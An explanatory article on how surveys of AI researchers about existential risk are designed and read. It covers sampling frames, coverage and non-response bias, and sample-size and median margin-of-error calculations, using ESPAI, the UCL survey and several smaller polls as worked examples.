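# Surveying AI Practitioners about AI Risk: Sample Size, Response Rates and the Representation of Stakeholder Groups

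## What a survey of AI practitioners can and cannot measure

Surveys of AI practitioners ask people who build, study or regulate AI what they expect from it and what worries them about it. Journalists and policymakers often cite the results as evidence of how seriously practitioners take the risk of catastrophe.

Two large recent surveys give very different impressions of how AI researchers view existential risk, the risk that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research group AI Impacts asks authors at leading AI publication venues for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked more than 4,000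 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that about 3% named existential risk.

People cite the ESPAI and UCL figures as answers to the same question, although the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median view across thousands of researchers is that extinction or a similar outcome has at least a 5% chance. In the headline of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers "Our survey suggests not".

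Computer scientists have polled one another about AI risk for half a century. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, questioned 67 of them. About half of those who answered on the risk of a "takeover" by intelligent machines thought it negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe that poll and their own of 2012–13, which drew 170 answers from four groups of experts. ESPAI was first run in 2016 and repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024, growing from 738 respondents in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023. The UCL team ran its survey in summer 2024 and published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. Such surveys were becoming more common by then. O'Donovan and colleagues describe surveys of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and of 2,352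 AI scientists, as well as a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Other teams now survey the same people repeatedly. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public who will answer questions over three years. Delphi studies put the same questions to a panel in several rounds and show its members the group's answers between rounds.

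### From a population to a published figure

If a researcher answered "5%" to ESPAI's extinction question in 2023, several decisions, mostly made by other people, determined whether that answer counted toward the published median.

The organisers first had to choose a target population, all the people whose opinion the survey should describe. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so organisers build a sampling frame, the list from which they invite people. ESPAI's frame for 2023 consisted of people who had published in 2022 at any of six conferences and journals. The UCL team listed people with AI papers on the preprint server arXiv.

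Coverage error arises because the frame and the target population differ. A company engineer who never publishes is missing from both lists. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the top venues for AI and ethics were missing. Such a gap distorts the result only if the missing people think differently from those on the list. The classic case, described in the sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* (2018), is the magazine *Literary Digest*'s 1936 poll of American voters. Its list of 10 million names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, which in the Depression over-represented richer people. They leaned towards the Republican Alf Landon, who lost to Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide.

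For the 2022 round, ESPAI's organisers invited a random half of the authors at two conferences. A different random half would have given a slightly different median, and this chance variation is called sampling error. The margin of error reported with a survey result covers only sampling error. It is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated surveys if there were no other errors. In 2023 the organisers invited every author whose address they could find, but they divided the questions among respondents at random to keep the questionnaire short, so chance still affected the results. The most general version of the extinction question had 1,321 respondents.

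In 2023, 15% of the people contacted for ESPAI took part. Non-response bias arises if those who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. People can also skip single questions, which is called item non-response. ESPAI had little of this, since on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

An answer can also fail to capture what the person thinks, which is called measurement error. ESPAI's organisers asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a random half of respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probability. The fixed-probabilities half put an even chance 17 years away, and the fixed-years half put it 34 years away. Because the split was random, the two halves should have held much the same views, so the format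 of the question probably produced most of the gap. The extinction question also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the stated probability belongs to literal extinction.

Finally, researchers turn the answers into a number. Some ESPAI respondents typed a calendar year such as 2033 where they should have entered a number of years, and the team converted it to 10. The choice of summary statistic matters far more than such corrections. The 1,321 answers to the general extinction question have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of respondents gave high probabilities.

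Salganik's *Bit by Bit* treats coverage, sampling and non-response errors as problems of representation (who is in the data), and wording and format errors as problems of measurement (what their answers reveal). Good work on one cannot make up for bad work on the other. Survey statisticians call this framework "total survey error". Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, note that estimating each component requires a burdensome design that most surveys do not attempt. Survey reports therefore usually give a figure for chance variation but none for the other errors.

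Even that figure may mean little, depending on how people got into the sample. In a probability sample, everyone on the sampling frame has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach or who volunteered, with no known chance of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on one such sample, an audience at Harvard University who were asked a version of ESPAI's extinction question before the event. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among ESPAI's researchers. People who attend an event about AI risk are an unusual group, which may explain part of the gap, but the organisers also point to a change in the wording, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

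Most surveys of AI researchers fall between probability and non-probability sampling. O'Donovan and colleagues call their method "purposive, convenience sampling", but they invited 99,516 authors chosen at random from their list. ESPAI's 2023 round went to every author with a findable address. In both surveys, authors had a roughly known chance of being invited, but the respondents were volunteers. Bit by Bit explains that the mathematical guarantees of probability sampling hold only when everyone in the sample responds.

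### Why more answers do not remove bias

If researchers ran the same survey 1,000 times, the results would vary. The width of their spread reflects the variance, or random error, and the distance from their average to the true value is the bias, or systematic error.

An invented example shows how differently sample size affects the two. Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers, of whom 30% are seriously worried about AI. Worried researchers answer surveys 20% of the time, and the others 10%. One team invites 1,000 researchers at random, and another invites the whole field.

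| Invented figures | Small survey | Large survey |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Replies from worried researchers | 60 | 6,000 |
| Replies from the others | 70 | 7,000 |
| Share worried among replies | 46% | 46% |
| Margin of error (usual formula) | ±8.6 points | ±0.9 points |
| Typical total error | 16.7 points | 16.2 points |

The true share is 30%, so both surveys have a bias of about 16 points. The typical total error in the last row is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The large survey had a hundred times as many replies, which cut the margin of error to a tenth but barely changed the total error. The large survey is arguably more dangerous, because its narrow margin of error can make readers confident in a wrong number. A simple random sample of eight people, all of whom replied, would have been about as accurate, so the large survey is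 said to have an effective sample size of eight.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use a formula that makes the mechanism visible:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of replies, and σ is the spread of opinion in the population. The first term, ρ, is the correlation between holding an opinion and having it recorded. In the large invented survey, ρ is only 0.14, but multiplying it by the other terms, 2.59 and 0.46, gives the 16-point error. If ρ stays fixed, a larger n substantially reduces the error only when nearly the whole population replies.

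Bradley and colleagues applied the formula to surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, using official counts as the true values. By May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by roughly 4 points. The Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 for one month.

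The vaccine case shows that a large sample does not guarantee an accurate estimate, though it does not prove that surveys of AI researchers have a bias of that size. An official count exposed the error in that case, but AI surveys have no equivalent. The UCL survey has more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 round, but readers can infer very little from that alone about which survey represents the field more accurately.

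### Belief, accuracy and advice

People who cite these surveys may want to know what a group believes, whether the belief is correct, or what anyone should do about it. A representative sample helps a survey measure what the group believes, but it does not make the belief correct. If every AI researcher in the world answered a perfectly worded question, the survey would measure their opinion exactly, but that opinion could still be wrong.

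The 2023 ESPAI survey asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance within 27 years. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Alpöge's collaboration may not strictly qualify, because the survey item specified a solution "without more input from humans", and the forecast allowed some chance of an early solution. Still, these results came about three years after the survey, much sooner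 than 27, and better sampling would not obviously have made the forecast more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides a broader check, comparing domain experts with "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) in a 2022 forecasting tournament. AI achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's, which supports using surveys to pool forecasts. But accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates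 of existential risk, so a good record does not yet show whose extinction estimate deserves trust. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also count a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides their uncertainty and diversity. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers refute this. The second is that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, so it may as well draw on informed ones. The first reason holds even if every forecast turns out wrong, because it requires only that respondents report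 their opinions honestly. The second requires informed guesses to be better than the alternatives, which nobody has been able to check for extinction.

Answers to questions about what should be done also depend on respondents' values. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, but they split over the pace of progress, with 35% saying slower progress would make them most optimistic and 38% saying faster progress would. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found strong opposition among machine learning researchers to working on lethal autonomous weapons. A representative sample could show that most researchers hold such a view, but not whether governments should act on it. As Sarma and colleagues point out, two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can weigh security against innovation differently. Knowing how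 a model works helps researchers judge what it might do, but gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should accept.

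## Deciding who counts and building the list of people to invite

A survey organiser needs a rule for deciding whether any given person belongs to the target population. "People who work on AI" is too vague, because two assistants sorting the same CVs would disagree about whom to include. A clearer rule is "people who published at NeurIPS in 2022", since anyone can check the proceedings of that conference, one of the largest in AI. However, this rule covers a smaller and somewhat different group.

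Organisers usually decide whom to invite by whether they have published research, because papers are public, carry dates and subject labels, and in many cases include an email address. Other rules suit some questions better but are harder to apply. A survey of what AI company staff think could invite employees of several named companies, but companies do not hand out staff lists. Professional societies do have lists of their members. In the survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. That figure describes people who join such a society, which can include a retired professor who still pays the fee but not a leading researcher who never joined.

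For its 2025 comparison of experts with the American public, the Pew Research Center defined experts as people living in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Presenters need not be researchers, so this definition includes some company and policy people whom a definition based only on publications would miss, but it excludes everyone abroad. According to a summary of Pew's results by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. A different definition of "expert" could have widened or narrowed that gap.

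### What the publication lists contain

For the 2023 round, ESPAI took about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues report finding 20,066 email addresses (92%) by searching the papers, the authors' other publications and elsewhere. Of these, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 that worked. About 15% of eligible authors therefore had no chance to answer. University addresses often lapse when people leave, so the loss may have fallen more heavily on recent graduates and people who had moved to companies.

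O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL drew on a much wider pool of researchers. They collected 43,325 articles posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 under any of four subject labels: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The articles had 165,226 different authors, and the team invited 99,516 of them, about 60%, at random. They chose arXiv because researchers in companies and the public sector use it too, but 77% of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

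Broad inclusion criteria also bring in people whom few would call AI researchers. When the UCL team asked respondents how far their job involved AI, 75% answered "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and 4.7% "slightly", while 32 people answered "not at all". Some of these authors had presumably contributed their knowledge of medicine or physics to a single paper. A question like this takes respondents a few seconds and lets analysts repeat every calculation with only the people who mostly work on AI.

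Bao and colleagues (2025) took names from Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and wrote only to corresponding authors, the people a paper names as its contacts. This makes addresses easy to find, but it excludes anyone who contributes to papers without ever being the contact. O'Donovan and colleagues consider the resulting survey of 2,352 AI scientists more robust than most. The largest group of these scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

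Five invented people show how the three publication rules work in practice.

| Invented person | ESPAI 2023 | UCL survey | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student with a 2022 NeurIPS paper, also on arXiv; the supervisor is the contact | On the list | On the list | Not on the list |
| Radiologist, third of eight authors on a 2022 computer vision preprint | Not on the list | On the list | Not on the list |
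| Professor whose last paper came out in 2021, at ICML and on arXiv | Not on the list | On the list | On the list if the contact, and if the period includes 2021 |
| Engineer who trains models at a leading AI company and has never published | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Civil servant who drafts AI regulation | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Whether the professor counts depends on the time window. A one-year window keeps out people who have left the field, but it also drops active researchers who published little that year. A four-year window keeps those researchers but lets in people who have since left. Neither window helps with the engineer or the civil servant, who need a different kind of list.

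Clerical errors can also affect the list. Two researchers who share a name can be merged into one entry, and a researcher who publishes under two spellings can appear twice and have two chances of being invited. Language further limits who can take part. The UCL questionnaire was available only in English, and the people sampled had also published in English. Of the respondents who named a country, 8% named China and 25% named the United States.

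### How much the missing people could change the result

The damage from an incomplete list depends on how many people it misses and on how different they are:

coverage bias = (share missing) × (average among people on the list − average among missing people)

If a share m of the target population is missing from the list, the true average is (1 − m) times the average on the list plus m times the average among the missing. Subtracting this from the average on the list gives the formula, which is m times the difference between the two groups' averages. The formula works for averages and percentages. It assumes that everyone on the list answers, so it measures only the error caused by leaving people off the list.

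Suppose a country has 10,000 AI researchers. Of these, 8,500 publish and are on the list, and 40% of them want AI development to slow down. The other 1,500 work at AI companies and do not publish, and 60% of them want it to slow down. Of all 10,000, 43% want a slowdown, but a survey of the whole list would find 40%. The formula gives the same error: 0.15 × (40 − 60) = −3 percentage points.

An error of 3 points would rarely change anyone's conclusion, but the same list can produce a larger error when the organiser uses it to describe a different population. Suppose the organiser uses it to report what *company* researchers think. If 1,000 company researchers publish and 1,500 do not, the list misses 60% of them. With the same percentages on each side, the error grows to 0.6 × (40 − 60) = −12 points.

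In a real survey, the organiser doesn't know what the missing people think but can still work out the lowest and highest values the true share could take. In the example, the true share would be 34% if none of the 1,500 unpublished researchers wanted a slowdown and 49% if all of them did. These limits are wide, but they depend only on an estimate of how many people are missing, and a reader can check whether a headline finding holds at both extremes.

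The formula does not work for ESPAI's headline figure, which is a median, but a similar calculation suggests that the figure is quite fragile. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 47% of those who received the general extinction question gave a probability of 10% or more. Had that share reached half, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%. Including people missing from the list would have raised the share to half if they made up about 6% of the field and all of them would have answered 10% or more. If only 70% of them would have done so, they would have had to make up about 13% of the field. The jump from 5% to 10% looks large partly because respondents favour round numbers, so the mean, 16.2%, is a steadier guide to how much coverage matters.

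When ESPAI expanded from two venues to six in 2023, authors at the four new venues held much the same opinions as authors at the original two. Seniority also had little effect on the probability that people gave to extremely bad outcomes. Adding a seventh conference of the same kind would therefore probably change the results little, and inviting only corresponding authors may do less harm than expected. Geography matters more, at least for predictions of timing. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. A list with too few Asian researchers would therefore tend to produce later predicted dates.

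These comparisons cover only people who publish. They give little reason to assume that someone who has spent five years inside a company, with access to unreleased models and a financial stake in their success, thinks like a published academic. Such a person could be more or less concerned about AI risk.

### Wrong invitations and absent companies in ESPAI 2024

The ESPAI organisers collected answers for the 2024 round in December and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, they wrote to 19,874 addresses, intending to reach authors who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and received 2,052 responses. They removed 472 of these (23%) because they came from people invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents counted in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

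Ineligible people on a list distort a result in the same way as eligible people missing from it. If the 472 ineligible respondents had differed from the eligible ones by 10 points on some question, keeping them would have moved the result by 2.3 points. The organisers could remove them because eligibility depended on a public record, namely whether a person had published at one of the venues in 2023. A rule such as "works mainly on AI safety" would have made ineligible respondents much harder to identify. Removing them does not fully fix the survey, because the 19,874 addresses presumably include other ineligible people who never replied, which complicates the response rate.

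Portfolio also reports a problem that deletion cannot solve. The ESPAI team thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, because these companies have published less and less at the six venues. A rule based on publishing therefore covers a shrinking share of these researchers, even if its wording stays the same. The researchers it misses are also the ones many readers most want to hear from. An organiser who keeps the rule could at least count the authors who list each company as their employer in each round, which would show how fast coverage is falling.

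### Samples taken without a list

Some of the highest published estimates of extinction risk come from groups of people attending the same event. Two such groups answered questions similar to ESPAI's.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, general question (1,321 authors) | October 2023 | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
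| ESPAI, question with a deadline (655 authors) | October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security (59) | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | More than two years after ESPAI 2023 | ESPAI's general question with a remark about "unimpeded" added in brackets | 40–60% band | 50.5% |

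Wording does not explain the summit's higher figure well. The attendees were asked only about the years before 2100, which should have lowered their estimates, yet their median was five times that of the ESPAI authors who were asked about a full century. Wording is a more plausible explanation for the Harvard result, since "unimpeded" may have led people to imagine AI development without any restraint.

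The difference in dates could account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it. When ESPAI repeated its general question in December 2024, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. If the mean had kept rising by about 2 points a year, it would still have been far below 34% in early 2026, though opinion may have moved faster as AI improved.

The summit brought together leaders and prominent thinkers from the communities that work on existential risk and AI safety, and few people devote a career to a danger they consider negligible. The 59 were also only those who had agreed to have their answers published. Grace and colleagues noticed that ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. Worried people may choose to think about the subject, or thinking about it may make people worried, in which case the summit's attendees could be better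 informed than the average author. These explanations are hard to distinguish with a survey, but under either one the attendees' median is a poor estimate of what the field as a whole believes.

The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a cleaner comparison because different groups estimated the same thing, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give medians of 0.38% for 88 superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk. The median therefore varied about twelvefold depending on which group was asked. The group of existential risk specialists is tiny, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9% to 14%, but even the low end is above the superforecasters' interval, which ends at 0.75%.

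Convenience samples can still suit narrower purposes. The Harvard organisers wanted to know whether a talk changed people's minds, so they could compare the same audience before and after it, whether or not that audience resembled any other group. The summit figures are useful for learning what the leaders of one community think, which matters because those leaders influence which research gets funded.

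Such samples do not fill the gap that publication lists leave at AI companies. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them put the chance of human extinction at roughly half, and another at 10% or more. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, includes Palisade's own warnings about the sample. Palisade had approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams were over-represented. The interviews give some well-placed people's reasons in detail, but they cannot provide the "average among missing people" that the coverage formula requires.

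Press polls often fall between surveys that invite people from a list and surveys of volunteers. In early October 2026 the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently about the same poll, Sandle (2026) writes that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Both figures can be true, since the second includes people who wanted a complete stop.

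The Cybernews eligibility rule is quite reasonable and about as broad as the UCL team's, but the value of the percentages depends on how Cybernews recruited the 103 respondents. If it had drawn them at random from a full list of eligible authors, and all of them had answered, the margin of error on the 40% would be about 9.5 points. If they were volunteers, no such margin would apply, and the poll would show only that some people who contribute to AI research hold these opinions.

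With 103 respondents, each person accounts for about one percentage point, so the 22.3% who told Cybernews that AGI already exists were 23 people. The timing may also have affected the answers. SMARTmania reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September, less than three weeks before the poll opened, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. The evidence would support a headline that about 40 of the 103 researchers who answered, a few weeks after that appeal, favoured slowing down.

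## Setting the sample size for a single estimate

With 103 answers, Cybernews could not have achieved a margin of error much below 10 points, even under perfect conditions. An organiser who wants a narrower margin can choose the margin first and then calculate how many answers it requires. This calculation is short for a percentage, such as the share of researchers who want AI development to slow down.

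Count each answer as 1 if the person holds the opinion and 0 if not. If a share p of the population holds it, one randomly chosen answer has a variance of p(1 − p). The survey's percentage is the average of n such answers, and averaging divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the survey's percentage and the true one. In large samples these chance errors follow a bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The margin of error, e, is therefore

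e = z × √(p(1 − p) / n), with z = 1.96

and solving for n gives

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

The organiser doesn't know p before the survey, so p is usually set at 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, to make n big enough whatever the true value is. A margin of 5 points then requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2 answers, rounded up to 385. A margin of 3 points requires 1,068, and a margin of 1 point requires 9,604. Halving the margin requires four times as many answers.

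The required margin of error depends on the claim. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 1,329 people answered the question about AI safety research, and 70% of them wanted society to prioritize it more. A 10-point margin, which requires only 97 answers, would have been enough to show a majority. By contrast, 47% gave AI-caused extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, and even a 5-point margin would be too wide to establish whether the true share was above or below half.

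Measuring a rare opinion precisely takes more answers than the standard calculation gives. About 3% of the UCL survey's respondents named existential risk as their main worry. With 385 answers, the margin on a share of 3% is 1.7 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 1.3% to 4.7%. Reducing that margin to half a point takes about 4,470 answers, which is close to the number the UCL survey received.

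### When the size of the population matters

The formula doesn't include the size of the population, because chance error depends on how many people answer when the population is much larger than the sample. In a small population, the sample can be a noticeable share of the whole, and only the people outside it leave any uncertainty. The finite population correction accounts for this by multiplying the margin of error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the size of the population and n is the number of people who answer, so the margin falls to zero if everyone answers.

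The number of answers needed becomes

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

where n₀ is the unrounded result of the first formula (384.16 for a 5-point margin).

| Population | Answers for ±5 points | Answers for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 policy specialists (invented) | 169 | 235 |
| 2,000 company researchers (invented) | 323 | 697 |
| 20,000 authors, about the size of ESPAI's 2023 list | 377 | 1,014 |
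| 165,226 authors, the UCL team's pool | 384 | 1,061 |

The finite population correction is worth making once the sample exceeds about 5% of the population. Below that, it narrows the margin of error by less than 2.5%.

The finite population correction can also make a survey with a low response rate look more precise than it is. ESPAI's 2,778 respondents in 2023 were 15% of the authors with working addresses, so the correction would reduce the margin of error from 1.9 to 1.7 points. But it assumes that chance alone kept the other 85% out of the sample, when they were invited and did not answer. It also treats the list as the whole population, so it is wrong to use for describing AI researchers in general, and organisers in ESPAI's position should leave it out.

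### From answers to invitations

The number of invitations to send is the number of answers needed, divided by the expected response rate and by the share of addresses that work. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, the response rate was 15% and 92% of addresses worked, so 385 answers would take 385 / (0.15 × 0.92), or about 2,790 invitations. The organisers found no address for 8% of the names they had collected, so getting 2,790 addresses would take a list of about 3,030 names.

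The organiser can only guess the response rate before sending invitations, and a wrong guess can mean sending far too many or too few. AI Impacts gives the UCL survey's rate as 4%, at which 385 answers would take 9,625 invitations. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 19,874 invitations produced 1,580 usable answers, or 8%, and at that rate 385 answers would take about 4,840 invitations. To guard against a wrong guess, the organiser can put the list in random order and send the invitations in batches. The first batch shows the real response rate, which the organiser can use to decide how many more to send.

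Dropouts increase the number of people who need to start a survey, especially for questions near the end. Grace and colleagues report that 95% of respondents finished ESPAI's 2023 questionnaire but only 73% finished the 2022 one. At the 2022 rate, 528 people would have to start the questionnaire to get 385 answers to the final question.

In small populations, the achievable sample size depends more on the response rate than on the formula. If the 300 policy specialists in the table responded at the same rate as the researchers ESPAI surveyed, the organiser would get 41 answers and a margin of error of about 14 points. Getting 169 answers would require replies from 61% of those with working addresses. The organiser has no one else to invite, so the effort has to go into persuading the people already on the list to respond.

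These margins are valid only if the respondents are a random sample of the target population. When most of the people invited do not reply, the margin is a lower limit on the survey's error, because it leaves out any non-response bias.

It can therefore be better to collect fewer answers and pay more for each. AI Impacts describes sending $50 to about 2,000 people, at a total cost of about $100,000. If the organisers had instead paid 1,000 people $100 each, the margin of error would have grown from 2.2 to 3.1 points. Suppose the original survey had a bias of 5 points (an invented figure). The smaller survey would be more accurate overall if the higher payment cut the bias below about 4.9 points. Nobody knows whether doubling the payment would have cut it even that much. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring what changes, which seems a better use of money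 than another thousand replies at $50 each.

### Questions that only some respondents see

A survey question can have far fewer answers than the survey has respondents. ESPAI's organisers showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. This random selection adds no bias, but it widens the margin of error because fewer people answer each question.

| Question in ESPAI 2023 | Answers | Margin on a share near 50% |
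|---|---|---|
| A question that every respondent answers | 2,778 | ±1.9 points |
| Extinction, general wording | 1,321 | ±2.7 points |
| Extinction within 100 years | 655 | ±3.8 points |
| When AI could do one particular task | about 250 | ±6.2 points |
| A question shown to 5% of respondents | about 139 | ±8.3 points |

Among the questions that need a precise answer, the one shown to the smallest share of respondents determines how many people the survey needs. A question shown to half of the respondents needs 770 people in the survey to get 385 answers. One shown to 5% needs 7,700. At ESPAI's response rate, getting 7,700 respondents would take nearly 56,000 invitations, almost three times the number of addresses its organisers had.

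ESPAI's organisers showed each respondent only one of three versions of the extinction question. If everyone had seen the general wording, its margin would have been narrower, close to 1.9 points, but readers could not have checked how much the answers depended on the wording. The share giving at least 10% was 47% for the general wording, 51% for the version about losing control of AI systems and 41% for the version with a 100-year deadline.

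Analysts can also pool the versions to recover some precision. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the three versions drew 1,489 answers in the 2024 round, and 51% of those answers were 10% or higher. The margin of error on that 51% is about 2.5 percentage points. However, the pooled figure combines answers to three different questions, so it would shift if the organisers routed people to the versions in different proportions.

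### The margin of error of a median

The most quoted ESPAI figure is a median, which needs a different calculation. Half of the population lies below the true median, so each randomly chosen answer has an even chance of falling below it, like a coin toss. Among n answers, the number below the true median averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n / 2. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.98√n. To get a 95% confidence interval, the analyst sorts the answers from lowest to highest and reads off the two at ranks

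n/2 − 0.98√n and n/2 + 0.98√n

For the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question, these are roughly the 625th and the 696th. AI Impacts notes that the 45th percentile of the pooled extinction answers is 5%, so the 625th answer, at the 47th percentile, is almost certainly 5% too. Since 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, the answers of 10% begin at about rank 700. The interval therefore runs from 5% to just under 10%, but the published 47% is rounded, and the exact share could be high enough to put the upper end at 10%.

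The version about losing control had a median of 10% from 661 answers. The median's confidence interval runs from rank 305 to rank 356, and the answers of 10% begin at about rank 322, so the lower end is below 10%. The shares of people who answered 10% or more, 47% for one wording and 51% for the other, suggest a much smaller difference in concern than the medians of 5% and 10%. A reader who saw only the medians might conclude that the second wording doubled people's concern.

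Respondents favour round numbers, so their answers bunch at values such as 5% and 10%. When the middle of the sorted answers lies near the border between two bunches, a few people can move the median from one to the other, as in these invented answers from 100 people.

| Answer | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 people | 30 people |
| 5% | 22 people | 18 people |
| 10% | 18 people | 22 people |
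| 40% | 30 people | 30 people |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | **15.2%** | **15.4%** |
| **Share giving at least 10%** | **48%** | **52%** |

The median doubled when four people moved from 5% to 10%. This is one reason to be cautious about interpreting the rise in ESPAI's median between 2023 and 2024.

Answer bands make jumps in the median larger. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the organisers asked their Harvard audience to choose from seven bands rather than write in a number. After the talk, the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, an apparent rise of 20 points. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people did not change their answer. The talk did shift opinion, since 29 people went up and 6 went down, but the median exaggerated the size of the shift.

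Bunching can also hide a change in the answers from anyone who looks only at the median. ESPAI's organisers ask nearly all respondents how likely it is that the long-run outcome of human-level AI will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

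### Choosing between the median, the mean and a threshold

The three summaries of ESPAI's general extinction question come from the same 1,321 people, but chance affects them differently.

| Summary | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% to just under 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 15.0% to 17.4% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 47% | 44.3% to 49.7% |

The margin of a mean is 1.96 × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the answers. Choosing a sample size for a mean therefore requires guessing how much the answers will vary. On this question s was 23 points, so a 2-point margin requires 509 answers and a 1-point margin requires about 2,030.

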